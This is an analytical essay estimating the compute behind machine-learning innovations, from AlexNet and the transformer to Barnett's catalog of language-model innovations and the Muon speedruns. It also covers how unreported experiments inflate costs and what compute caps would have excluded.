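Development made up 82% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours, up from 41% for the earlier models. The 2026 paper understates this increase because it misreads the 2025 figure and puts the earlier share at about 50%. Development of the earlier models had about half the environmental impact of their *final training*, which makes it about a third of the total by energy.

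### What AI companies spend on experiments

Companies rarely publish logs, so estimates of their compute start from spending. Using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. The final training runs of its released models, such as GPT-4.5, accounted for only about $500 million of that.

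Both numbers are rough. The documents dated from September 2024, so they included a projection for the last quarter. They also listed $1 billion of research compute spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two, giving $2 billion for 2024. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion.

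Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. Final runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. Research compute spending was therefore about 4 times the cost of the final runs at MiniMax, 8 times at Z.ai and 10 times at OpenAI.

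The ratios would probably be smaller in FLOP than in dollars. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a carefully prepared final run, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between jobs. If OpenAI's other research work ran at half the utilization of its final runs, a ratio of 10 in dollars would be a little under 6 in FLOP. Morrison and colleagues are mistaken in writing that lower utilization would make the gap larger in FLOP.

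Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the idea is right, the compute needed for a result depends partly on how much other companies have already revealed.

The compute used for final training runs can fall even as a developer's total spending on research compute rises. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training took less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

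### An automated search that counts its failures

When software runs the experiments, it can log the failures as well as the successes. *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a language model, GPT-5.5, proposes changes to a neural network's code. The system trains each changed network from scratch, measures the result and uses it to guide the next proposal.

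The team could not publish exact GPU-hours because of company policy, but they give orders of magnitude for a complete search, including failed attempts and retries. Searches on language-model pretraining took thousands of GPU-hours, those on recommendation ranking and reinforcement learning took hundreds, and those on predicting how long people watch a video took tens.

The language-model search started from a small transformer with 185 million parameters and about 97 billion tokens of text. The short formula gives the compute for one full-size run:

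6 × 185 × 10^6 × 97.4 × 10^9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP

Peng and colleagues used the same total GPU compute for each of two search methods. The direct method trained every proposal at full size, which allowed 70 attempts plus five runs of the starting design. None achieved the required 1% relative improvement in accuracy. The other method first tested 500 proposals on 2% or 5% of the text, then put the best ones through larger tests. Of the 39 it trained at full size, 13 met the threshold.

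One search therefore took about as much compute as 75 full-size runs, or roughly 8 × 10^21 FLOP. On H200 chips at 35% of their peak speed, that would be about 6,500 GPU-hours, which fits the published "thousands". A paper that described only the best network and its final run would have reported about one seventy-fifth of the compute. The compute required also depends heavily on the search method, since the same budget produced 13 successes or none, depending on the method used.

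Even this account leaves out the tuning of the starting networks, the preliminary studies and the compute that GPT-5.5 used to write its proposals. The discoveries were modest. The best one averaged the network's weights over roughly the last fifth of training, a variation on a known technique, and raised accuracy from 40.25% to 41.25%. The ratio of 75 is for refining an existing design, and finding something as new as the transformer could take more.

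### Would AlexNet or the transformer look expensive?

The table multiplies the figures for the two headline runs by ratios from these projects. The transformer figures start from the operation count for the big model. Rental prices are based on the $289 to $981 that Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 for that model's training run.

| Ratio | AlexNet, FLOP | Time on its two cards | Transformer, FLOP | Time on one eight-GPU machine | Transformer, rental price |
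|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (headline run) | 5 × 10^17 | 5.5 days | 9.6 × 10^18 | 3.5 days | $289–$981 |
| 1.6 (SmolLM3) | 8 × 10^17 | 9 days | 1.5 × 10^19 | 6 days | $460–$1,570 |
| 10 (OpenAI in 2024) | 5 × 10^18 | 8 weeks | 9.6 × 10^19 | 5 weeks | $2,900–$9,800 |
| 75 (Meta's search) | 3.8 × 10^19 | 14 months | 7.2 × 10^20 | 9 months | $22,000–$74,000 |
| 2,000 (grammar program) | 1 × 10^21 | 30 years | 1.9 × 10^22 | 19 years | $580,000–$2 million |

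The lowest ratio is too low for both AlexNet and the transformer. AlexNet's reported experiments alone used about 18 times the compute of its headline run, if each comparison took a full run, and the transformer's used about four times. The highest ratio is too high for AlexNet if all the experiments ran on the computer that trained it, which had time for at most about 66 full runs. Unless much of the work ran on the university's computers, AlexNet's total lies between roughly 9 × 10^18 and 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

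Two cards running for a year make 730 card-days, which would have been a lot of computation for an academic project in 2012. It is about 29 times what Cireşan and colleagues used for their 250 networks on one small data set. The equipment would still have been cheap, because the extra experiments needed only more time on the same two gaming cards.

The transformer project can be compared with the largest translation systems of 2016. By the machine-time estimates in the transformer paper, the project would have matched one of Google's recurrent networks for French if it used 6 times the compute of its final training run, and an ensemble of those networks if it used 48 times. At 2,000 times, it would have used about 40 times as much as the ensemble, which would look like a lot of compute for 2017, even at Google.

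A ratio of 2,000 to the *big* model is hard to believe, though, because most of the reported experiments used the base model, which trained in 12 hours. Two thousand base runs would have taken about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and kept six eight-GPU machines busy for five and a half months. At the prices Strubell and colleagues used, those runs would have cost between $82,000 and $280,000, close to their figure for the grammar program. The team at Google could have used that much compute, but there's no evidence that it did.

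These comparisons are also unfair to the transformer, since they count the compute for its whole project but only for its rivals' finished systems. The recurrent translators must have had failed runs too. If both teams' projects took ten times the compute of their headline runs, the transformer still needed less compute by the same factor. Unreported work changes the ranking only if one team searched much more than the other, and neither published enough to tell. It does change the absolute cost, however. At a ratio of 75, a well-funded university group could still have paid for the transformer project, but few could have afforded it at 2,000.

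### The ideas that failed

Nearly all of these ratios come from projects that produced something worth publishing. If 20 groups try different ways to train deeper networks, each uses the same amount of compute, and only one succeeds, then even a complete log of the winning project covers only a twentieth of the compute the field used. Barnett's catalog has this survivorship bias by design, because it takes its innovations from two successful language models. The direct search at Meta is an example of the work that usually goes unreported. It used as much compute as the successful search but found nothing that met the threshold, and we know about it only because Peng and colleagues needed it as a comparison.

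A failed idea probably uses less compute than a successful one, because researchers stop once the results look bad. In Meta's better search, the first tests of all 500 proposals took about as many training steps as 19 full-size runs, less than half the total for the 39 runs that followed. But failed ideas may far outnumber successful ones, and no one has added up their compute across the field.

Counting all the compute behind an innovation, including failed attempts, would be hard. Failures seldom lead to papers, and one comparison run can serve several ideas at once. Company spending comes closest to a complete count because it includes failed experiments. Of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, about $4.5 billion went to something other than the final runs of released models. But that sum also covers synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, and we can't tell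 from it how many ideas the company tested or how many worked.

Barnett suggests interviewing researchers about how much of their compute goes unreported. This would help estimate the compute used in unreported runs for successful projects, but an estimate for the whole field would also require answers from people whose ideas nobody adopted.

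## How close were these budgets to the largest of their day?

AlexNet's main training run was among the largest in the world in 2012, even though it used about $1,000 worth of graphics cards. The transformer ran on a machine that cost over a hundred times as much, yet it used 30 to 900 times less compute than the largest runs of its time, depending on which run it is compared with. From AlexNet to the transformer, the compute used for landmark papers grew about 16-fold, while the compute used for the largest runs grew about 11,000-fold.

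### The six runs next to the largest

Most of the FLOP figures in the comparison below come from Epoch AI's table of training runs, which goes back to 1950, and they differ slightly from the estimates in earlier sections. Epoch's table has no figure for batch normalization, so that row uses one of the six networks behind Ioffe and Szegedy's ImageNet record. Hardware prices are rough launch prices: $500 for a GTX 580, $1,000 to $5,000 for the better cards of 2015, and $129,000 for an Nvidia server with eight P100s. The last column repeats the comparison using only the runs on OpenAI's 2018 chart.

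| Innovation | Date | Headline run, FLOP | Chips | Rough price | Largest run of the previous 12 months | Headline run as a share of it | Share on the 2018 chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | July 2012 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1 GTX 580 | $500 | Google's 16,000-core network, 6.0 × 10^17 | just under 1/2 | no earlier run |
| AlexNet | Sept. 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 2 GTX 580s | $1,000 | Google's 16,000-core network, 6.0 × 10^17 | 4/5 | 2.8 times |
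| Adam | Dec. 2014 | 6.2 × 10^14 | not stated, one GPU would do | under $1,000 | SNM-skip, 3.0 × 10^20 | 1/480,000 | 1/15,000 |
| Batch normalization | Feb. 2015 | 2.2 × 10^18 | Google cluster of unknown size | unknown | SNM-skip, 3.0 × 10^20 | 1/135 | 1/4 |
| Residual connections | Dec. 2015 | 1.0 × 10^19 | probably 8 GPUs | $8,000–$40,000 | AlphaGo Fan, 3.8 × 10^20 | 1/38 | just under 1/2 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 8 P100s | $130,000 | GNMT, 6.6 × 10^21 | 1/890 | 1/890 |

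SNM-skip is a Google language model, and AlphaGo Fan is an early version of DeepMind's Go program. Google's 16,000-core network came out at about the same time as dropout, so counting it as earlier is a judgment call.

Small differences in these ratios mean little, because even the estimates Epoch AI grades as most certain could be off by a factor of three in either direction. AlexNet's run, for example, may well have been larger than Google's.

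The two sources disagree most about 2014 and 2015. OpenAI's chart has only 15 results, chosen partly because they were well known, and it omits both SNM-skip and AlphaGo Fan. Omitting SNM-skip is defensible because it isn't a deep network and instead predicts words from statistics about word combinations. The largest deep network of 2014 in Epoch AI's table is Seq2Seq, the recurrent translator, at 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly eight times OpenAI's figure for the same system. Most of that gap probably comes from how ensembles are counted. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) counts one network even where a result came from several. The data file for *AI and Efficiency* lists the whole Seq2Seq ensemble at 0.465 petaflop/s-days, exactly five times one of OpenAI's two estimates for a single network.

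Adam used a tiny share of the largest budget of its day mostly because it was a training rule. Such a rule works on any network, so Kingma and Ba could start by testing it on small ones.

One can also compare the six with ordinary successful systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted a trend line to well-known systems, leaving out a group of exceptionally large ones. The line starts at about 4 × 10^16 FLOP in September 2012 and doubles every 5.7 months. AlexNet used about 12 times as much compute as the line gives for its date, and ResNet-152 used about twice as much. The transformer was small even by this standard, using only about a fifth of what the line gives for June 2017.

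The transformer was much closer to the frontier in hardware price than in FLOP. OpenAI thought in 2018 that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, roughly 10 to 70 times the price of the transformer's machine. But the purchase price exaggerates what a single run costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that buying the hardware for a frontier run costs 10 to 100 times as much as the hardware's depreciation and electricity during that run. The difference is larger for the transformer's headline run, which took three and a half days. Its machine cost at least 130 times as much as renting equivalent hardware for that run. The purchase price was therefore a real barrier only for groups that couldn't borrow or rent a machine.

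### How two gaming cards came close to the record

Google's network is the best test of whether AlexNet was near the frontier, because it used much more hardware. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) reports that the network trained for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Even at $1,000 a machine, the cluster would have cost $1 million.

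Dividing Epoch AI's estimate by the running time gives the speed the cluster actually achieved:

6.0 × 10^17 FLOP / 259,200 s ≈ 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s

AlexNet's two cards averaged about 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the thousand machines together were about as fast as five gaming cards. Each core averaged about 145 million operations per second, while a core of that period could in theory do billions. The estimate may be off by a factor of several, but even at ten times the speed, most of the cluster's capacity would have gone unused.

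Training one network on many machines is hard because its weights have to be kept consistent across them. Google's team split the network itself across machines, which then had to exchange results during each pass. It also ran several copies of the network on different images. Each copy sent its corrections without waiting for the others, so the copies worked partly from outdated weights. Waiting for every copy avoids that problem but leaves fast machines idle. Each additional copy also helps less, because averaging the corrections from 10,000 images often gives a step not much better than one from 1,000.

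OpenAI describes the same limits. Between 2012 and 2014, few groups had the software to train on many GPUs, so most notable results used one to eight. From 2014 to 2016, the largest runs used 10 to 100 GPUs. Training more copies of the model in parallel brought diminishing returns, so larger runs had limited value.

Two language models from 2007 in Epoch AI's table support this explanation. They used 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, on 400 and 1,500 processors respectively, and both exceeded what AlexNet used five years later. They counted how often short sequences of words occur in a huge body of text. Counting is easy to divide among machines, since each can count its own share of the text and the totals can be added at the end. Enough machines existed for a much larger run than AlexNet's, but nobody could yet use them well to train a single neural network.

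AlexNet thus passes both parts of the test, because its hardware was cheap and its training run was among the largest for a neural network at the time. But a four-GPU run from the Swiss lab IDSIA matched its compute within about two months, and in January 2013 a Google language model trained on 180 processors used more than five times as much.

Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that machine learning had a "compute overhang" from 2010 to 2018, meaning that experiments were small compared with the computing power available. If so, a group could take the lead just by scaling up a method that worked, as long as its software used the chips efficiently. Krizhevsky had spent years writing such software, which was scarcer than graphics cards in 2012.

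### How far below the frontier was the transformer?

The ratio of 1/890 looks solid because both sources give it, but they seem to share a single guess. OpenAI's estimate for GNMT, Google's recurrent translator, starts from 96 K80 cards running for nine days:

96 × 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 777,600 s × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP

The version in Google Translate was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more text than the research version but went through it once instead of ten times, so it would have taken 10 to 100 times more compute. OpenAI multiplied the research version's compute by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, though nobody outside Google knows whether that multiplier is right. The result is 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

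Other rivals give smaller gaps:

| Compared with | FLOP | Transformer's share |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, production version | 6.6 × 10^21 | 1/890 |
| Neural architecture search, all networks | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1/300 |
| Xception, one image network on 60 GPUs for a month | 4.4 × 10^20 | 1/60 |
| GNMT, research version | 2.1 × 10^20 | 1/28 |

Xception is probably the fairest comparison, since it is a single network with a known number of GPUs and running time. The architecture search is the least fair, because its total covers thousands of networks. A better comparison for the search is all 22 of the transformer's reported translation runs, which together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/55 as much as the search. If the transformer's unreported work was as extensive as that in the grammar program with 4,789 training jobs, the whole transformer project might have matched the search.

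The transformer was still well below the frontier on every line of the table. Much of the gap had opened quickly, when the frontier jumped. Sevilla and colleagues date the jump to late 2015, when companies began training flagship systems with 10 to 100 times more compute than the existing trend, starting with AlphaGo. They think OpenAI estimated tenfold growth a year because it treated the flagships and the ordinary systems as one trend. Epoch AI later estimated that compute for the ten largest runs grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, though it left out two AlphaGo versions when it looked for changes in the pace. With the same budget in mid-2015, the transformer would have been within a factor of ten of the largest deep networks.

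### What the expensive projects produced

The 16,000-core network was meant to learn from pictures without labels. It was an autoencoder with nine layers and a billion connections, trained to rebuild its input while keeping most of its neurons inactive. It trained on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, at 200 × 200 pixels instead of the 32 × 32 common in such work. The team suspected that earlier networks had learned only edges and other simple features because researchers had shrunk their networks and data to fit their computers.

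One neuron learned to respond to faces without labels, and others learned to respond to cats and human bodies. After further training with labels, the network achieved a 70% relative improvement over the previous best result on 22,000 ImageNet categories. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post from the time, says its author's confidence in scaling up rose "several notches".

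Hardly anyone copied the method, however. Image researchers instead followed AlexNet, which came out a few months later and learned from labeled images. Google kept using the distributed training software for speech, language and images. Language models later learned from unlabeled data too, but with a different kind of network and training task. I think the project's design failed, but the reasoning behind it was partly right.

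Neural architecture search was Barret Zoph and Quoc Le's attempt to automate the design of networks. Le had also been the lead author on the 16,000-core network. A controller network proposes a design for an image classifier, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. The program trains that classifier on CIFAR-10 and uses its accuracy as a reward to adjust the controller, which then proposes another design. By OpenAI's count, the search trained 12,800 networks on 800 K40 cards in 28 days. Each network took about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, a third of AlexNet's headline run, so the total compute was large only because the search trained so many networks.

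Very few groups could repeat that architecture search. In 2018, Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI reported a version in which the candidate networks share weights instead of each starting from scratch. It cut the compute about 1,000-fold, to less than a day on one gaming card, and found designs almost as good. A later search of this kind produced EfficientNet-b0, which matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute. Meta's 2026 system follows the same search loop, with a language model in place of the controller.

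AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, learned Go without human games. Its network suggested moves, a search program looked ahead to find better ones, and the network then trained to predict the search program's choices and the winner. Repeating this over millions of games made both stronger. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is around 20,000 times the compute used to train the transformer. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough cost estimate of $35 million.

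Epoch AI's figures for AlphaGo Zero's compute differ by a factor of more than 150. An older analysis put it above 10^23 FLOP, over ten times anything before 2017, but the current table lists 6.5 × 10^20. The most likely explanation is that the new figure leaves out the games the program played against itself, which took most of the compute. A copy of the database on DataHub has a separate field for compute used to generate training data, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The older total seems the better measure of the budget, since AlphaGo Zero could not have learned anything without those games.

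DeepMind soon extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi, and other groups built Go programs on it. The method spread much less widely than the transformer, partly because it needs a setting like a board game, where a program can try moves with little compute and the winner is certain. AlphaGo Zero also depended on residual connections and batch normalization, which took less compute to develop.

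### Did anyone adopt ideas from the big runs?

It would be easy to conclude from these three projects that big budgets rarely paid off in methods. Other cases point the other way.

Seq2Seq was the largest deep network of 2014 in Epoch AI's table. Its design, an encoder followed by a decoder, became standard and carried over to the original transformer. But the Montreal group that added attention to translation published a similar design the same month, using about a fifth of the compute of a single Seq2Seq network.

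The mixture-of-experts translator of January 2017 used 64 GPUs and about 13 times as much compute as the transformer. Several of the strongest open language models, including DeepSeek-V3, now use mixtures of experts. The large amount of compute probably did matter here, since the method is meant to make very large networks practical.

The paper on Inception v3, a Google image network that took 10^20 FLOP, introduced label smoothing, which the transformer team used. Xception relied heavily on a form of convolution that takes less compute, and later networks for phones adopted it. It isn't obvious that either idea needed as much compute as its paper used.

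Epoch AI's table lists only seven runs of 10^20 FLOP or more from before the transformer, two of them versions of AlphaGo. At least three of the seven, Inception v3, Xception and architecture search, produced something other researchers went on to use. That's a good record for so few projects, arguably better than the average small paper's. Projects that used less compute may have produced most of the landmarks simply because there were far more of them.

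### Who decides what counts as a landmark?

People call a method a landmark only afterwards, usually because many others adopted it. That could make ideas that need little compute look more important than they were when they appeared, because an idea that thousands of people can test will get more users, improvements and citations than an equally good one that few can test. Anyone with a single GPU could try dropout or Adam on their own problem the week they read about it, and adding a residual connection takes about a line of code. Checking the original architecture search required 800 GPUs for a month.

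Ease of adoption depends on how much compute an idea takes to use, which can differ a lot from how much it took to find. Architecture search at first required a lot of compute for both, and a version that needed 1,000 times less removed the obstacle for other groups. A method that took a huge amount of compute to discover but none to use would still be easy to adopt. Label smoothing is close to that, if one counts Inception v3's whole budget toward its discovery. So ease of adoption favors discoveries made with little compute only to the extent that such methods also tend to need little compute to use.

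The published lists are also biased. OpenAI sorted its results by compute into the chart and a separate list of those that used modest amounts, so we can't use either to estimate how often important ideas need little compute. Setting a record is one of the ways a system can qualify for Epoch AI's list, and large runs set more records.

Sevilla and colleagues also expect less-cited papers to have smaller compute budgets than the famous ones in their data. If they're right, a small compute budget isn't enough to make a paper famous.

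No one seems to have run a fair test. Such a test would start from ideas chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every new training method at one conference in 2015, and compare the compute that went into each with how widely people used it ten years later.

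## Have innovations become more expensive since the transformer?

Innovations now take more compute in absolute terms than they did when the transformer appeared. In a catalog of ideas behind two leading open language models, the compute for a typical published idea grew about 2.5-fold a year, from around 5 × 10^19 FLOP in 2017 to around 4 × 10^22 in 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs grew faster, so a typical idea probably takes a smaller share of a frontier compute budget than it used to. Ideas that took little compute also continued to appear. Muon, a training rule that several of the largest open models now use, came out of contests in which a training run lasts minutes or even seconds.

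### Thirty-six innovations from two language models

Barnett started from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest open models of 2024, because their developers had described the training in unusual detail. The catalog also covers the three earlier models that these two built on. It lists the pretraining innovations that the developers implemented, regardless of citation count, plus a few that the developers said had inspired a change.

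As with the transformer, each FLOP total covers every model trained for the original paper. Hardware capacity is based on the number and type of chips. Some researchers supplied figures by correspondence, but 13 of the 36 innovations still have no hardware figure. The table gives examples from across the range.

| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP | TFLOP/s | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
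| AdamW | 2017 | Changes how Adam penalizes large weights | 1.76 × 10^19 | 329 | Academic |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Simplifies layer normalization | 1.37 × 10^20 | 149 | Academic |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | Mark a token's position by rotating its query and key | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1,000 | Industry |
| PTD-P | 2021 | Combines three ways of splitting training across chips | negligible | 479,000 | Industry |
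| FlashAttention | 2022 | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | Academic |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Lets several attention heads share keys and values | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2,200 | Industry |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10^23 | unknown | Industry |

Multi-token prediction took nearly 10,000 times as much compute as the transformer's reported experiments. At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, the transformer's experiments would cost between $50 and $220 today, and those for multi-token prediction between $460,000 and $2.1 million.

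Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations, and academic groups produced seven. Among the innovations with measurable compute, the median is about 4 × 10^20 FLOP for academic groups and 10^22 FLOP for companies. Age explains part of that gap, since half of these academic innovations date from before 2020, compared with four of the 21 from industry. Academic groups sometimes used large machines, too. For a paper on splitting long texts across chips, one group used hardware with a capacity of 400,000 TFLOP/s, or about 400 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many developers were using by 2024.

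### Many chips, almost no operations

Nine innovations used negligible FLOP, and most of them, like ZeRO, change how chips work together but not the mathematics of training. But seven of the nine ran on hardware with a capacity of about 5,000 TFLOP/s or more. PTD-P ran on the equivalent of about 1,500 A100s, the chip Nvidia sold before the H100, and a method for reducing training memory ran on the equivalent of about 1,100.

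These ideas took few FLOP but were out of reach for a small group. The other two were within reach. One is SentencePiece, a program that splits text into tokens, and the other is a 2014 technique for scheduling work inside a single GPU, tested on hardware of 4.5 TFLOP/s, not much more than AlexNet's two cards.

### Growing budgets, shrinking shares

For the 27 innovations with measurable FLOP, Barnett found that compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year. The computing power a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending per innovation roughly doubled each year.

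Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute for training frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for that rate. Its 2024 analysis, which covered frontier models of every kind, had put growth since 2018 at 4.2-fold. If an innovation's compute grows 2.53-fold a year and a frontier run's grows 5-fold, then over seven years the innovation's share changes by a factor of:

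(2.53 / 5)^7 ≈ 0.0085 ≈ 1/118

An idea that took 1% of a frontier run at the start would take less than 0.01% at the end. Small differences in the yearly rates change this result a great deal:

| Innovation growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Share after seven years, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3.38 (top of interval) | 5 | 1/16 |
| 2.53 | 4.2 | 1/35 |
| 2.53 | 5 | 1/118 |
| 1.86 (bottom of interval) | 5 | 1/1,000 |

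The drop is much smaller when innovations are compared with actual runs. The transformer's reported experiments took about 1/165 as much compute as the production version of GNMT, the largest run of the preceding year. The median for the catalog's eight innovations from 2024 is about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1/410 of the 5 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra. By this comparison, the share fell only 2.5-fold in seven years.

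Both parts of the calculation contribute to the difference. Compute for the largest runs grew about 7,600-fold from GNMT to Gemini Ultra, whereas fivefold annual growth over seven years would give 78,000-fold. Compute for innovations grew about 3,000-fold from the transformer to the 2024 median, whereas Barnett's trend implies 660-fold. GNMT's figure is partly a guess, and the transformer paper alone doesn't represent 2017 well. Innovations' compute has probably fallen as a share of the largest run's, but the estimated drop could be threefold or a hundredfold, depending on which runs are compared.

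### Why the 2024 innovations look so expensive

An innovation from 2024 could enter the catalog only if Meta or DeepSeek adopted it within months. That favors ideas the two companies had developed themselves and tested on large models, and seven of the eight 2024 entries came from one of them. An idea that a university developed with little compute and published in 2024 would probably have taken longer to reach a major model, so it would be missing. Some entries are follow-ups to earlier work. The catalog counts DeepSeek's test of fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to fill a gap in a text, separately from the 2022 paper that introduced the method. It also counts DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction separately from the original.

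In a simple trend fitted to Barnett's table, compute grows about 2.6-fold a year, close to the published rate. Without the eight innovations from 2024, it grows about 2.1-fold a year. The rise therefore doesn't depend on that one year, but the catalog may overstate its pace.

Relying on two model families has other limitations. Developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek produced five of the 17 innovations cataloged for DeepSeek-V3. The catalog contains only published successes, so it omits anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret. Those unpublished ideas may have taken more compute, since researchers at those companies had more of it.

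The catalog also leaves out post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant or teach it to reason. Barnett expected innovations in these stages to need less compute, because post-training used much less at the time, but warned that this might change. Post-training took about a fifth of all GPU-hours for the more recent Olmo 3.

### What a limit on compute would have ruled out

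Governments could try to slow AI progress by capping the compute available to researchers. Barnett tested two caps by counting how many of the 36 innovations exceeded them. One was the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the other was the hardware capacity of eight H100s, about 8,000 TFLOP/s. Each cap would have excluded about half of the innovations, and Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

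The result for GPT-2 doesn't depend on an exact figure for its compute. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy says in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that GPT-2 was trained on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, that is about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Seventeen of the 36 innovations used less compute than that, and doubling the estimate raises the count only to 19.

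But nine of those 17 pass because they used very few FLOP, and five of the nine needed far more than eight H100s. If both caps had applied, at most 12 of the 36 innovations would have met them. Of the 13 innovations with no hardware figure, 12 took more than 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. At 35% of peak speed, eight H100s would have needed over a year for each of six of those 12, and more than four years for multi-token prediction.

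Barnett points out that the count could also exaggerate the effect of a cap, since researchers could run smaller experiments or accept longer running times. The count gives every innovation the same weight, so losing the transformer would count the same as losing a small improvement in memory use.

The same caps would become more restrictive each year if budgets kept growing. If the catalog's trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and run on about 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less compute than the frontier runs of 2025 used.

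### Muon started in contests that take minutes

Like Adam, Muon is a rule for turning gradients into changes to a network's weights. Adam treats a layer's weight matrix as a long list of separate numbers, while Muon works on the matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of the gradients, M, which can be written as:

M = UΣVᵀ

U and V contain directions, and Σ contains the strength of the update in each. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength. A few strong directions usually dominate an update, so equalizing the strengths lets the network learn from the weaker directions too.

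Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead rescales M, calls the result X, and applies one formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This takes only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. If an update has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, both become about 0.7. *Muon optimizer* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method makes training over 30% more sample-efficient, reaching the same result with roughly a quarter fewer examples, and adds less than 3% to the running time.

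Keller Jordan developed Muon with other contributors while trying to set speed records. Many of its details came from a contest to train a network on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible, according to a copy of the contest's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*. With Muon, the record fell from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100. Even at the chip's full speed, a 2.6-second run takes less than 10^15 FLOP, about the same as the largest run in the original Adam paper. Muon also drew on theoretical work by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had shown that a simplified form of Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, makes the same kind of update and had suggested a fast way to calculate it.

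In the other contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records, and later accounts list the ones that followed.

| Date | Record | Main change or source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
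| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Rotary embeddings, better learning rate |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| November 8, 2024 | 7.8 minutes | Many changes to the network, faster number format |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | Further changes by contestants |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Further changes by contestants |
| August 2026 | 1.23 minutes | Improved version of Muon |

The starting run processed 10 billion tokens, which took about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP by the short formula. If the chips ran at the same fraction of peak speed in the first run with Muon, that run took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than half the operation count for the big transformer of 2017. Assuming a third of peak speed, a run at the 2026 record takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, less than AlexNet's headline run.

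Nobody has published the total compute for all the attempts behind Muon. A thousand runs like the first Muon record would come to 4 × 10^21 FLOP, a little above the median for the innovations in Barnett's catalog that used measurable compute. So although a single record run used little compute, the whole search may not have used unusually little. There are also many failures to count. Michael Crawshaw, a researcher quoted in *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), describes the past decade's attempts to replace Adam as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses".

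### From speed records to trillion-parameter models

The contestants soon tried their methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training it to match GPT-2 on a test of common sense cost $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's own program. That saving came from the whole set of improvements. In early 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used Muon to train a model that activates about 3 billion parameters for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. That run took about 10^23 FLOP, about 25,000 times as much as the first speedrun with Muon.

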